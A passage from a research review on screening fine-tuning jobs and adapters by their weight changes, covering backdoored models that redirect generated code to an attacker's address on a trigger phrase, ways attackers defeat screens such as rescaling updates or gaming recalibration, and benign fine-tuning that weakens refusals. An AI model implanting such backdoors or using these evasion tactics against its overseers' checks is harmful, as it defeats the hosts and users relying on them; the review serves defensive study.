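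The screen needs a comparison with clean fine-tunes because the base model largely determines which tokens stand out. Without that comparison, the token rankings of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Differences in training recipe could also cause false alarms. In one test, Khilar's screen wrongly flagged two of six clean models, but none after Khilar rescaled each update to the typical norm of the clean updates. All of these models were full fine-tunes. Khilar also found that attackers who know the method can defeat it.

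Bulut looks for the backdoor's effect rather than its trigger. The main experiment used Gemma 3 270M, a small model fine-tuned to write code for web requests. When a secret phrase appeared in the prompt, the backdoored models wrote code that contacted a different web address. A fixed script summarised each weight change on one page, with two tables of 40 rows:

- The first lists tokens that match the main output directions of the update, across all layers.
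- The second covers only the feed-forward block in the last layer. The script passes single tokens from sample answers through this block, once with the base weights and once with the fine-tuned weights, and lists the tokens whose scores rise most.

All the sample addresses ended in ".test", while the attacker's address ended in ".invalid". In one backdoored model, the second table showed that fine-tuning raised the score of "invalid" at the token "test", which none of 22 clean fine-tunes did. A reader could work out the substitution from this row.

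A language model then read the page, six sample tasks and a brief describing what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and described the substitution correctly in all 40. It flagged none of the 80 clean models in the matched sets, which shared random seeds and other settings with the backdoored ones. In a larger group of 320 clean models, each with its own seed and data, it flagged seven (2.2%).

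Two checks suggest that the language model was using the relevant evidence. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the substitution, the language model flagged none of the 47 models. When the brief listed the new address as the customer's request, it flagged only one. The brief lets the reviewer distinguish a backdoor from a similar change the customer requested, which a score based only on weights cannot do.

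But the language model may not have added much to the script. A simple rule applied to the same page also caught 40 of the 47, although it flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. The difference in performance across all comparisons was not statistically significant.

Results varied more with the type of backdoor. The reviewer caught 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to another new destination and 11 of 16 that used a look-alike address. It caught only 6 of 15 that added a request and none of the 12 that changed a single character in the address.

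### Why the page missed the adapters

The reviewer flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters when it read the weight summary. Bulut had checked the behaviour of every adapter and confirmed that the backdoors worked, but most of the pages the reviewer read contained no evidence of them.

The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the last feed-forward block was identical to the base model's. As a result, the second table, the one that could show which word replaced which in full fine-tunes, was empty. The first table covered attention, but it listed a form of "invalid" for only seven of the 48 adapters, and the reviewer flagged none of those seven.

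When given a comparison of the models' outputs instead, the same language model flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one of 48 clean ones. For the comparison, Bulut ran the base and fine-tuned models on the six sample tasks, supplied the correct answers, and recorded which alternative tokens had become at least twice as likely after fine-tuning. None of the tasks contained the trigger, so the backdoored models still wrote the correct address, but fine-tuning had made the wrong ending more likely, and this showed up in the comparison.

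Running the whole model captures the effect of a change in any matrix. An altered attention matrix changes the input to the last feed-forward block, which can change the final answer even if that block's own weights stay the same. The failure on adapters therefore came from this particular summary, and another weight-based method might still detect the same backdoors.

### What separates the successes from the failures

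Whether a screen detects a backdoor depends mainly on whether its training set included similar ones. With Alpaca and AdaLoRA, Pitzalis and colleagues changed only the training set, and Z-PEFT went from perfect separation to poor or reversed rankings. TRACE's average AUROC for backdoors also rose above 0.5 only when it had backdoored references. A near-perfect result on familiar attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a screen would handle a new one.

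Which matrices a screen reads also matters. *Token-Level Generalization* replaced the outputs of selected matrices in one backdoored adapter with those from a clean adapter, four layers at a time. Replacing the output of the feed-forward block's final matrix in layers 18 to 21 reduced the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 3%, while replacing the value matrices' outputs never reduced it below 47%. PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT were tested mainly on adapters that changed only query and value matrices. In an adapter that also changes the feed-forward blocks, those two matrices may contribute little to the backdoor.

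Weight changes can help detect a backdoor without being its cause. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A host therefore may not be able to remove a backdoor by reversing the changes that led a screen to flag it.

Model size may be another obstacle, but the evidence is mixed. Khilar cites TrojAI, a research programme on backdoor detection, which concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models and degrades significantly on large, complex ones. The drop in performance between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in *Token-Level Generalization* fits that conclusion. But PEFTGuard was 99.7% accurate on familiar backdoors in a 13-billion-parameter model, and in Bulut's small follow-up, the substitution stood out more clearly at 1 billion parameters than at 270 million.

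There may also be backdoors that no practical screen can find. Khilar cites proofs that, for some types of neural network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test, even if the tester has all the weights. Those proofs do not cover fine-tuned language models, and Khilar also cites an argument that backdoors learned from training data are easier to recover. This distinction favours hosts that train on customers' datasets over hosts that accept uploaded adapters, since a customer can write an adapter's weights directly.

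## What do these screens assume about ordinary customers' data?

A screen that works on researchers' fine-tunes will work on a host's customers only if the two groups are alike in the ways that matter. Screens rely on some or all of these assumptions:

- **Resemblance:** benign updates are more like one another than like harmful ones.
- **Coverage:** the benign jobs in the reference set are like those that real customers submit.
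- **Content:** harmful jobs differ from benign ones in what they teach the model, not merely in their training recipe.
- **Stability:** the mix of customers and training methods stays roughly the same after the host sets its threshold.

Some screens assume that ordinary customers' datasets resemble one another, which is often false. A screen that has labelled harmful examples can work without this assumption. Researchers have done only narrow tests of whether a screen's examples cover the range of ordinary data, and a study of public image adapters found that a classifier relied partly on the training recipe.

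### A precedent in federated learning

In federated learning, several participants train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. In each round, the server sends participants the current weights, each participant trains on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates, usually by averaging them. Like a host that receives adapters, the server has access to the weight changes but not the data.

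*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single malicious participant can steer an average to any value. It proposes a rule, Krum, that excludes updates too far from the rest. With n participants, of whom f may be malicious, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and the server uses the update with the lowest score.

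Suppose five participants, one of them possibly malicious, send the single-number updates 1, 2, 3, 5 and 50. Krum scores each update by adding the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The update of 2 has the lowest score, 1² + 1² = 2, while the update of 50 scores 45² + 47² = 4,234. Krum picks 2, whereas the average would be 12.2.

The proof that Krum works assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, as they would be if everyone trained on random samples of the same data. But the participant who sent 50 might be honest and have data in a different language, and Krum would still ignore that update.

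*RSA* (2018) noted that this assumption arguably fails in federated learning. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) showed what happens when it fails by training a model to recognise handwritten digits with 20 participants, all of them honest. Some digits were much rarer than others in the training data.

| How the server combines updates | Accuracy when participants' data is alike | Accuracy when it differs |
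|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Median of each weight | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) | 98.6% | 82.6% |

When the data differed, models trained with the three protective rules learned the most common digits but little about the rest. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) compared eight rules and also found that some fail on varied data even with no attackers present. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (2023) reports that even rules that exclude attackers can exclude some honest participants too.

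As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues propose averaging the updates in small random groups before applying the rule. With groups of s updates, the expected squared difference between honest groups falls by a factor of s, but the share of groups with an attacker in them can be up to s times the share of attackers. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that such fixes also take more computation. They would not help a host, which has to judge each customer separately, because averaging would hide a harmful update among the others in its group.

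A host's customers probably differ from one another more than participants in federated learning do, since those participants are at least building the same model. False positives also do more harm to a host, which may lose a customer by flagging a harmless job, than to a federated server, which loses a little accuracy when it discards a harmless update.

### Outliers and labelled examples

Two groups of researchers have tested these rules on language models. In both experiments below, three of the ten participants trained on harmful answers, and the other seven trained on ordinary conversations from one of two public collections. An automated classifier judged the final model's answers to harmful requests, and the figures are the percentage it judged safe.

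| Experiment and ordinary data | No attackers | Attackers, plain average | Attackers, best older defence | Attackers, trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, LMSYS-Chat | 66.2 | 26.0 | 27.9 | Not tested |
| Ye and colleagues, WildChat | 43.3 | 12.3 | 14.0 | Not tested |
| Tao and colleagues, LMSYS-Chat | 75.8 | 14.8 | 20.6 | 66.0–77.1 |
| Tao and colleagues, WildChat | 53.9 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 51.4–54.8 |

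The older defences barely helped. To find out why, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, examined a more varied group of six honest participants using three datasets and four malicious ones using two. The cosine similarities between the participants' updates showed no clusters that separated honest from malicious, and Krum gave two honest participants no weight. Ye and colleagues suggest that honest and malicious training have similar aims, since both teach the model to answer directly and in detail.

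The probe in the last column comes from *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026). It is a logistic regression on the changes to the LoRA B matrices in the model's first layer, fitted beforehand to updates labelled benign or malicious. With the probe, the model was in most cases about as safe as it would have been without attackers. The malicious updates therefore contained evidence of harmful training that their distance from the other updates did not reveal.

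The same thing happened with image adapters. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* tested whether unusual adapters could be found without labels. It left one category out of the examples of normal adapters and checked whether that category stood out. Textures and scenes did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.92. Faces grouped by age, the category most relevant to child safety, had an AUROC of 0.49, which is about chance. A host that flagged outliers would have blocked harmless texture adapters and missed the adapters it cared about.

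A screen that has only benign examples depends most on benign jobs resembling one another. One such screen flags any job whose update norm is far above the benign average. TRACE and the trained backdoor detectors can work when benign jobs vary, but only if their reference sets cover that variety.

### How varied real adapters are

The same UK government researchers surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large model-sharing platform. They could determine each feature discussed below for more than 90% of the adapters, and the percentages are shares of those adapters.

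| Feature | Most common | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 16 (47.4%) | 4 (17.5%), 32 (14.8%), 64 (5.2%), 2 or less (4.8%), 8 (3.3%), 128 (1.7%), other (5.3%) |
| Layers changed | Attention plus feed-forward or projection layers (64.2%) | Feed-forward or projection layers only (20.5%), attention only (13.1%), some convolution layers (2.2%) |
| Base model family | FLUX (68.7%) | SDXL (18.5%), Stable Diffusion 1.5 (4.0%), several smaller families |

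This is far more variety than most reference sets contain. Every adapter in the researchers' main benchmark had a rank of 8, 16 or 32, as do about two-thirds of the adapters in the survey. The benchmark used Stable Diffusion 1.5, the base model for only 4% of the surveyed adapters, though the researchers repeated the main tests on SDXL and a FLUX model. Their singular-vector fingerprint uses attention matrices, so it would probably have nothing to measure in the fifth of adapters that leave attention unchanged.

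A host also can't reliably match an adapter with benign controls made the same way. Only 21% of the adapters came with a detailed training record, including the learning rate and optimiser, and all of these came from one training program. Another program, which produced 45% of the adapters, recorded little more than the base model, the length of training and a trigger word. Uploaders can also edit these records.

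The survey covers image adapters on one platform, so its percentages may not hold for language models. But language model hosts do accept a wide range of settings. Fireworks, for example, accepts ranks up to 64, while Bao and colleagues tested TRACE only up to rank 16.

### Benign jobs that reference sets leave out

The benign references for TRACE cover only general conversation, school mathematics and short Python programs. Bao and colleagues again used code and mathematics as the benign examples when they tested the score on newly assembled data, and they kept the same benign sources when they switched to a different harmful dataset. These tests support the claim that TRACE can handle unfamiliar harmful data, but they provide much less evidence about how it treats ordinary customers whose data is unfamiliar.

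Their broader test used 13 public sources but combined them within each job. A real customer is more likely to submit thousands of examples of one kind of text, such as insurance claims, court judgments or game dialogue. Combining many sources may average out peculiarities that would be strong in such a job.

A screen can rank jobs backwards if its reference set doesn't match the task. Bao and colleagues also scored their jobs with PEFTGuard, the neural network that detected familiar backdoors almost perfectly. Its AUROC for harmful compliance was between 0.15 and 0.43 in their four main comparisons, so it usually rated the harmful job as the safer one.

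Some benign jobs should also move a model a long way. Training it in a language it handles poorly changes its predictions for almost every word, and training on a large specialist corpus takes many steps. At 16 examples per step, one pass through 10,000 examples takes 625 steps, compared with 100 in the standard experiments on TRACE. If the norm grows with the square root of the number of steps, this job would move the model 2.5 times as far from the base model as a 100-step job with the same recipe. One pass through 100,000 examples would move it almost eight times as far. A norm threshold set on short jobs would flag both, whatever the data contained.

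The size of an update does not affect its TRACE score, but much of the update for a new language might lie in directions that TRACE's averages do not cover. For the earlier example update (6, 10, 50), the averages account for only 136 of the squared norm of 2,636, or about 5%, and the rest does not affect the score.

The host could decline to score jobs for which this percentage is unusually low. It would first have to find out what percentage is normal, because the averages do not fully explain familiar jobs either. In a test on Llama, Bao and colleagues found that training on a mixture of harmful and benign data produced an update quite different from the matching blend of a purely harmful update and a purely benign one.

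### Reinforcement learning changes fewer weights

Reference sets made by supervised fine-tuning may also be a poor guide to customers who use other methods. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this leaves many weights unchanged, even when training can change all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) found that about 5% to 30% of weights changed by more than a numerical tolerance across seven reinforcement learning algorithms.

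An update that changes few weights can have as large a norm as one that changes them all. If training changes 10% of a million weights by 0.01 each, the norm of the update is √100,000 × 0.01, or about 3.2. Changing all million weights by 0.0032 each gives the same norm. A host that offers both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore cannot assume that reinforcement learning jobs will fall below a threshold set on supervised ones, and should measure their norms separately.

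The pattern of change is more likely to cause problems. A classifier trained only on supervised jobs might treat a sparse update as abnormal, much as Paul's classifier may have learned to recognise the training method instead of the harm. This applies mainly to full fine-tunes, because an adapter's product BA usually changes nearly every entry of a matrix, if only slightly.

### Recipe, dataset or content

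Suriyakumar and colleagues distinguish three things that a classifier might pick up from an adapter's weights:

- **Training artefacts** are traces of how someone made the adapter, such as its rank, its learning rate or the size of its update.
- **Dataset identity** is whatever is peculiar to one collection of training images, such as its style.
- **Content** is what adapters for the same subject have in common across datasets, training runs and recipes.

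All three can help separate harmful from benign adapters in a test, but an attacker can change the recipe without changing what the adapter does. Relying on training artefacts can also lead a screen to flag honest customers whose recipes resemble those used to train harmful adapters.

This happened with adapters that Suriyakumar and colleagues downloaded from CivitAI. They collected about 500 ordinary adapters and 500 specialised in adult sexual content, all for SDXL, and compared the training records where available.

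| Median setting | Ordinary adapters | Adult adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1,616 | 1,776 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Rank | 32 | 64 |
| Scaling constant α | 16 | 32 |
| Training images | 360 | 590 |

Longer training, a higher learning rate and a higher rank all tend to enlarge the update. A classifier that used only the norm of each layer's update did about as well as one that used a compressed copy of the weights. The norm-based classifier could learn that adult adapters tend to have large updates without learning anything about their content. It would then be more likely to flag a landscape artist's adapter trained at rank 64.

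The TRACE experiments avoid this problem because harmful and benign jobs used the same recipe. Bao and colleagues also checked whether the score only measured text length. After they controlled for the average length of prompts and answers, the score's correlation with the harmful share was still between 0.95 and 0.98. But the scale of the scores depends on the recipe, so TRACE might do better or worse on a real service if harmful customers preferred certain settings. Those settings would also affect the scores of honest customers who used them.

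### Gaussian probing

To get closer to content, Suriyakumar and colleagues measure what an adapter does to the model's internal activity. Image models of this kind create a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. The method, Gaussian probing, uses that process but stops before there is a picture:

1. The host draws many samples of random noise, called probes.
2. It runs the adapted model on each probe for 30 steps, without turning the result into an image.
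3. At every step, it records the activity in one or more layers of the model.
4. It averages these records over all steps and probes.
5. A linear classifier, fitted to adapters of known purpose, labels the adapter from the average.

With m probes and T steps, the average is

Φ = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(νⱼ)

where H⁽ᵗ⁾(νⱼ) is the activity at step t for probe νⱼ. For a small weight update, the adapter shifts this activity by approximately J ΔW, where J describes how sensitive the activity is to each weight. Weight changes that have no effect on the model's computation drop out, whereas a classifier on raw weights would still count them.

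By the same approximation, doubling the update doubles the shift, so a recipe that produces larger updates should also produce larger shifts. It would take an experiment to find out whether the classifier relies on this difference in size.

Gaussian probing also takes more compute than a screen that only does arithmetic on the weights. With 1,024 probes and 30 steps, the host has to run the model 30,720 times for each adapter.

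### Results on controlled and public adapters

In a controlled study, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adult adapters with randomly chosen recipes, using ranks from 4 to 256 and from 1 to 1,000 steps. The two groups had similar update norms, so the size of an update did not reveal which group it belonged to. They compared Gaussian probing with a raw-weight classifier, which compresses each layer's update to 256 numbers by random projection. They repeated the comparison on three base models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev.

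| Test | Raw weights | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled adapters, random split | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| Controlled adapters, datasets left out of training | Better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX | Better on SDXL |
| CivitAI adapters for SDXL | AUROC 0.920 | AUROC 0.924 |
| The same adapters, with every layer's update rescaled to norm 1 | AUROC 0.832 | AUROC 0.943 |
| Adapters specialised in child sexual abuse material | AUROC 0.68–0.87 | Found all of them |

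Raw weights did better than Gaussian probing on unfamiliar datasets for two of the three models, but Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute this to dataset identity. They trained classifiers to tell pairs of datasets apart. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, classifiers using raw weights could separate two ordinary datasets or two adult ones. Classifiers using Gaussian probing were close to chance on those pairs and did well only when one dataset was ordinary and the other adult.

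That test shows what information the raw weights contain, but not which part of it the adult-content classifier used. The classifier did well on datasets it had never seen, which it should not have done if it had only memorised its training datasets. It may have used the datasets' content, or some other feature that the adult datasets share.

The rescaling test is better evidence of a shortcut. Suriyakumar and colleagues fitted both classifiers to unmodified CivitAI adapters, then tested them on adapters rescaled so that every layer's update had a norm of 1, as an attacker might do to hide a large update. The raw-weight classifier got worse, but Gaussian probing did not. The size of the drop is uncertain because 0.832 has an error margin of ±0.095. They say the rescaled adapters work as before, but giving every layer's update the same norm changes the balance between layers, so some adapters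 may have produced different images.

Using the direction of the parameter changes is another way to avoid the shortcut. The singular-vector fingerprint identified age just as well after *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* equalised the norms. On adapters with varied recipes, the fingerprint was better than Gaussian probing at identifying age (0.993 against 0.967) and animal or plant genus (0.987 against 0.860), but slightly worse across all seven categories (0.976 against 0.986). Combining the two methods raised the score across all seven categories to at least 0.993, so each seems to detect something the other misses.

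Only the last row of the table tests detection of the harm that motivated the research. Authorised organisations held the abuse adapters, and Suriyakumar and colleagues neither possessed nor trained any. Gaussian probing identified all 18 abuse adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX. It also flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters on the first two models and 4.2% on FLUX, though some of the flagged adult adapters may have been trained on abuse material.

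These results are encouraging, but the sample is small. A method that misses 15% of abuse adapters would still catch all 18 about one time in 20. The ordinary and adult adapters came from CivitAI and the abuse adapters from elsewhere, so the groups may also differ in training recipe or software. The researchers had no matched controls to rule this out, and they present the result as evidence that the groups are separable, not as a forecast of accuracy in use.

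Language models do not start from noise, so a host would need a different standard input. Bao and colleagues tested CANARY, a method of roughly this kind, which compares a language model's internal activity on a set of probes before and after fine-tuning. Its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.73 in their four main comparisons, well below that of TRACE.

### When the customer mix changes

A well-chosen threshold can still go out of date. Tao and colleagues saw this within a single training run. As the learning rate fell and the shared model changed, participants' updates drifted away from those used to fit the probe, and the probe became less reliable. One of their solutions is to stop revising each participant's trust score after the early rounds. Another is to have each participant train a separate copy of the model from a fixed starting point, used only for checking.

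Every job begins from a released base model, so a host already has a fixed starting point. But when customers move to new base models, the host needs new references. In the survey of image adapters, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the three main families, accounted for only 4% of adapters, so a host with references for that model alone could have screened very few of those on the platform.

Training software could cause a more sudden change. Two programs produced about two-thirds of the surveyed adapters, and many people probably keep the default settings. Suppose the norms of benign updates follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.6, and the host flags anything above 13.2, two standard deviations over the average. If a new default made every update 20% larger, the share of benign jobs above the threshold would rise from about 2% to about 27%, even if no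 customer changed their data.

Customers can also arrive in groups. When OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027, some of its customers may move to other hosts and bring kinds of work that those hosts have rarely seen.

The host could keep up by recalibrating on recent jobs, but it does not know which of them are benign, and attackers could exploit this. Karimireddy and colleagues describe an attack in which malicious participants copy one honest participant, making that participant's data look typical. With 5 attackers among 25 participants and varied data, the accuracy of a model trained with Krum fell to 37%, even though every update the server received could have come from an honest participant. On a hosting service, a group of accounts could submit many harmless jobs with large updates, wait for the host to raise its threshold, and then submit a harmful one. A host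 can prevent this by recalibrating only on fine-tunes it has trained itself, but then it has to notice on its own when customers start doing something new.

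## What if harmless data weakens the model's safeguards?

Researchers usually train and test parameter-change screens on fine-tuning jobs labelled harmful or benign according to their training data. But a customer with no bad intent can submit ordinary examples, which would be labelled benign, and get back a model that refuses far fewer harmful requests than the base model did. Whether a screen should flag that job depends on whether it is meant to detect harmful training data or weakened safeguards.

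### Ordinary data, fewer refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), who also ran the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, described three levels of risk in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. At the first, the training examples are openly harmful. At the second, they contain nothing toxic but teach the model to put obedience first. At the third, they are ordinary. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, also weakened the safeguards of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, though less than the attacks did. The researchers imagined a developer who adapts a model into a chatbot for high-school students, trusts its original safety training and never notices that the safeguards have weakened.

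The largest recent study found the same effect in newer models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using only benign data. They sent each one 288 harmful requests, and another language model judged whether the answers complied. Most runs used LoRA with the same settings and 1,600 training examples, and the researchers repeated each run with three random seeds. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of the requests. Afterwards it complied with these percentages:

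| Training data | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 59.0 | 34.4 | 47.2 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 57.6 | 34.0 | 44.1 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 38.2 | 42.7 | 35.8 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Across all the models, compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 fine-tunes. The highest rate was 91.7%, for Ministral-8B trained on Code-Alpaca, although its rate was already 24.3% before fine-tuning. Maths and medical data usually did little damage. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where training on GSM8K raised compliance by 23 to 35 points, so a host could not assume that maths data is safe.

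*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss after fine-tuning for one pass through Dolly. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how willing and specific it was. The average score on harmful requests rose from 0.026 to 0.300 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.088 to 0.204 for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 0.095 to 0.224 for Qwen2.5-32B.

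Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Offset Learning* that some of the public datasets treated as benign in this research contain examples that moderation tools flag. In their experiments, ordinary benign data did comparatively modest damage, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model, data and training recipe.

### Why the model refuses less

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The model might forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful might work against its training to be harmless.

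Cao and colleagues tested for one form of forgetting, in which the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted a linear classifier to each original model's internal activity at the last token of the request, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The classifiers still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.9987) in all 138 versions, including the one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

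The change showed up slightly later, at the last token before the answer begins, where harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones. In the fine-tunes with weakened refusals, a classifier fitted at this position kept a median of 38% of its original separation, compared with 87% in the others. This suggests that the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but that the distinction had less influence on how they began their answers. However, the classifier shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The near-perfect AUROC also depends partly on the choice of test requests, because the classifier was weaker on requests from other sources even before fine-tuning.

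*DataShield* (2026), which proposes a filter for training data, reached a similar conclusion using a different measurement. After benign fine-tuning, harmful and benign prompts were still clearly separable inside the model, but the model had become more likely to comply.

Wang and colleagues argue that the danger of fine-tuning depends on the change in behaviour that training requires, as well as on the content of the examples. If training replaces refusals with answers, the change can carry over to harmful requests even when every example is harmless. An honest customer might cause this by teaching an overcautious model to answer ordinary medical questions. The resulting weight update might also resemble one from harmful training, since both teach the model to answer instead of refusing.

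### Drift towards harmful directions

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* looks for the cause in the weights. It proposes that ordinary fine-tuning gradually moves a model in the same directions as harmful fine-tuning. To find these "danger directions", the researchers fine-tuned each model on 3,000 harmful examples from one of two datasets and subtracted the original weights. They made a "safety direction" by training the model to prefer safe answers. During an ordinary fine-tune, they then measured how far the model had moved along each direction V:

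projection = ‖ΔW‖ × cos(ΔW, V)

Training Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples steadily raised its projection onto the danger directions, while its projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero. Its safety score, assigned by a separate model, fell from about 5 to below 1. Most of the fall came late. The safety score was still 4 when the danger projection had reached about 6, which suggests that the model could drift somewhat before its safeguards failed.

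The danger projections also rose in the other five combinations of model and dataset. More data produced more drift. Increasing the number of Alpaca examples from 3,000 to 50,000 raised Qwen's final projection onto one danger direction from about 8 to 12 and lowered its safety score from 3.8 to −0.3.

These results fit the account but do not establish it. The projection depends on the size of the update, so it can grow even if the direction stays the same. With a cosine of 0.1, doubling the norm from 30 to 60 doubles the projection from 3 to 6. Safety also tends to fall as training continues and the update grows, so a larger projection would accompany lower safety whether or not one caused the other.

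A more serious gap is the lack of a benign direction for comparison. The danger directions and the ordinary fine-tunes both came from supervised training on example answers, whereas the safety direction came from preference training, so some of the drift may be an effect of supervised training in general. The researchers did show that moving a model along the danger directions makes it less safe, but a direction taken from Dolly might do the same, since training on Dolly weakens safeguards. Projecting the same runs onto a benign direction, such as one from maths training, would help show how much of the drift comes from supervised training itself.

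TRACE compares updates with benign references, and its scores for benign jobs mostly did not rise with longer training. But those runs were far shorter than the Dolly run on Qwen, which took about 6,250 steps, so they do not rule out a specifically harmful drift later in training. They do suggest that a host should know how far ordinary jobs move along a danger direction before treating movement along it as suspicious.

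### Scoring single training examples

If some examples push the model towards danger more than others, a host could find them before training. The same paper proposes a score for this, called SQSD (Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation):

1. The host calculates how one small training step on the example would change each matrix.
2. For each matrix, it takes the cosine of that change with the danger direction and subtracts the cosine with the safety direction.
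3. It adds up the results across all the matrices.

In symbols, the score of an example z is

SQSD(z) = Σₘ [cos(ΔWₘ(z), V_danger,ₘ) − cos(ΔWₘ(z), V_safety,ₘ)]

where m runs over the matrices. Suppose there is one matrix with two entries, the danger direction is (1, 0) and the safety direction is (0, 1). An example that changes the matrix by (4, 3) scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, while one that changes it by (3, 4) scores −0.2. Using cosines removes the size of the change, which matters because short answers tend to produce large training steps whether or not they are risky.

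To test the score, the researchers ranked the examples in a dataset by risk, took five groups of 1,000 from highest to lowest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Qwen3-8B after training on Dolly. The second row uses a reward model that rates the text of each example for safety without using weights.

| Ranking method | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
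|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Reward model | 59.8 | 14.9 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 5.5 |

With SQSD, the rate of harmful answers fell at every step from the highest-risk group to the lowest in 10 of 12 settings. Scores calculated on Llama-3.1-8B also produced the same steady decline on Qwen3-8B, from 42.6% to 1.6%.

This is better evidence than the drift curves because it predicts the outcome of new training runs. But the method's advantage over a reward model that reads the text is smaller than it looks in the table. Averaged over all settings, the gap between the highest- and lowest-risk groups was 49.9 percentage points for SQSD and 43.8 for the reward model. The reward model did worse mainly at ordering the groups in between, and differences between neighbouring groups can be partly due to chance. In the study by Cao and colleagues, changing only the seed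 shifted compliance by up to 26 points.

The choice of checkpoint also favours SQSD. The score depends on which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, the host uses to calculate the training steps. In three of the 12 settings, the researchers passed over the checkpoint that their rule ranked first because, they explain, it did not consistently predict the loss of safety. A host with a new dataset would not know which checkpoint to choose until it had trained the models whose safety it wanted to predict.

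SQSD needs the training examples, so it could not help with uploaded adapters. A host could project a finished adapter onto a danger direction, but the paper's ordinary fine-tunes all moved in that direction too.

### Intent, data and effect

"Is this job harmful?" can mean three things. Suppose a small company wants a writing assistant and fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B on 1,600 Alpaca examples, as in the first run in the table of compliance rates.

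| Question | Answer for this job | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the customer intend harm? | No | The customer's purpose and conduct |
| Was the training data harmful? | No | The training examples |
| Is the resulting model less safe? | Yes, compliance rose from 0.7% to 59.0% | The model's answers to harmful requests |

If the company had trained on maths problems instead, the answers about intent and data would be the same, but the model would have complied with only 0.3% of harmful requests. The answers can also differ when the data or the intent is harmful. A company that builds content filters may train on harmful text for a good reason, and an attacker's training run may be too short to have much effect.

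A weight update is better evidence about the training data than about intent, which it doesn't show directly. If an attacker and an honest customer submit the same data and the provider trains both models with the same settings and seed, the updates will be essentially identical. Different data pushes the weights in different directions, but the training settings and seed also affect the update.

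In principle, the update is most relevant to the question of what effect fine-tuning had, because the update and the base model together determine how the fine-tuned model will respond to any prompt. In practice, nobody can reliably predict those responses from the parameter changes. TRACE's correlation with attack success, for example, came largely from differences between kinds of training. Its references also get their labels from the data, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a benign job left the safeguards intact.

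A screen's measured accuracy can depend heavily on whether "harmful" describes the training data or its effect on the model. All 138 fine-tunes by Cao and colleagues used benign data, but 84 of them raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points. A screen that flagged exactly those 84 would have a false positive rate of 61% if judged by the data and no errors if judged by the effect. The customer's choices don't always determine the effect label, because the random seed can change it. For four of the 40 combinations of model and dataset trained with LoRA, some seeds crossed the 10-point threshold and others did not.

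### Test, repair or question

The host cannot tell from a flag based on the weights which of these problems a job has, if any. It should usually test the model first, because a test measures the effect directly and the host can run one without accusing anyone. The host should compare the results with the base model's, since a model like Ministral-8B may comply with many harmful requests even before fine-tuning.

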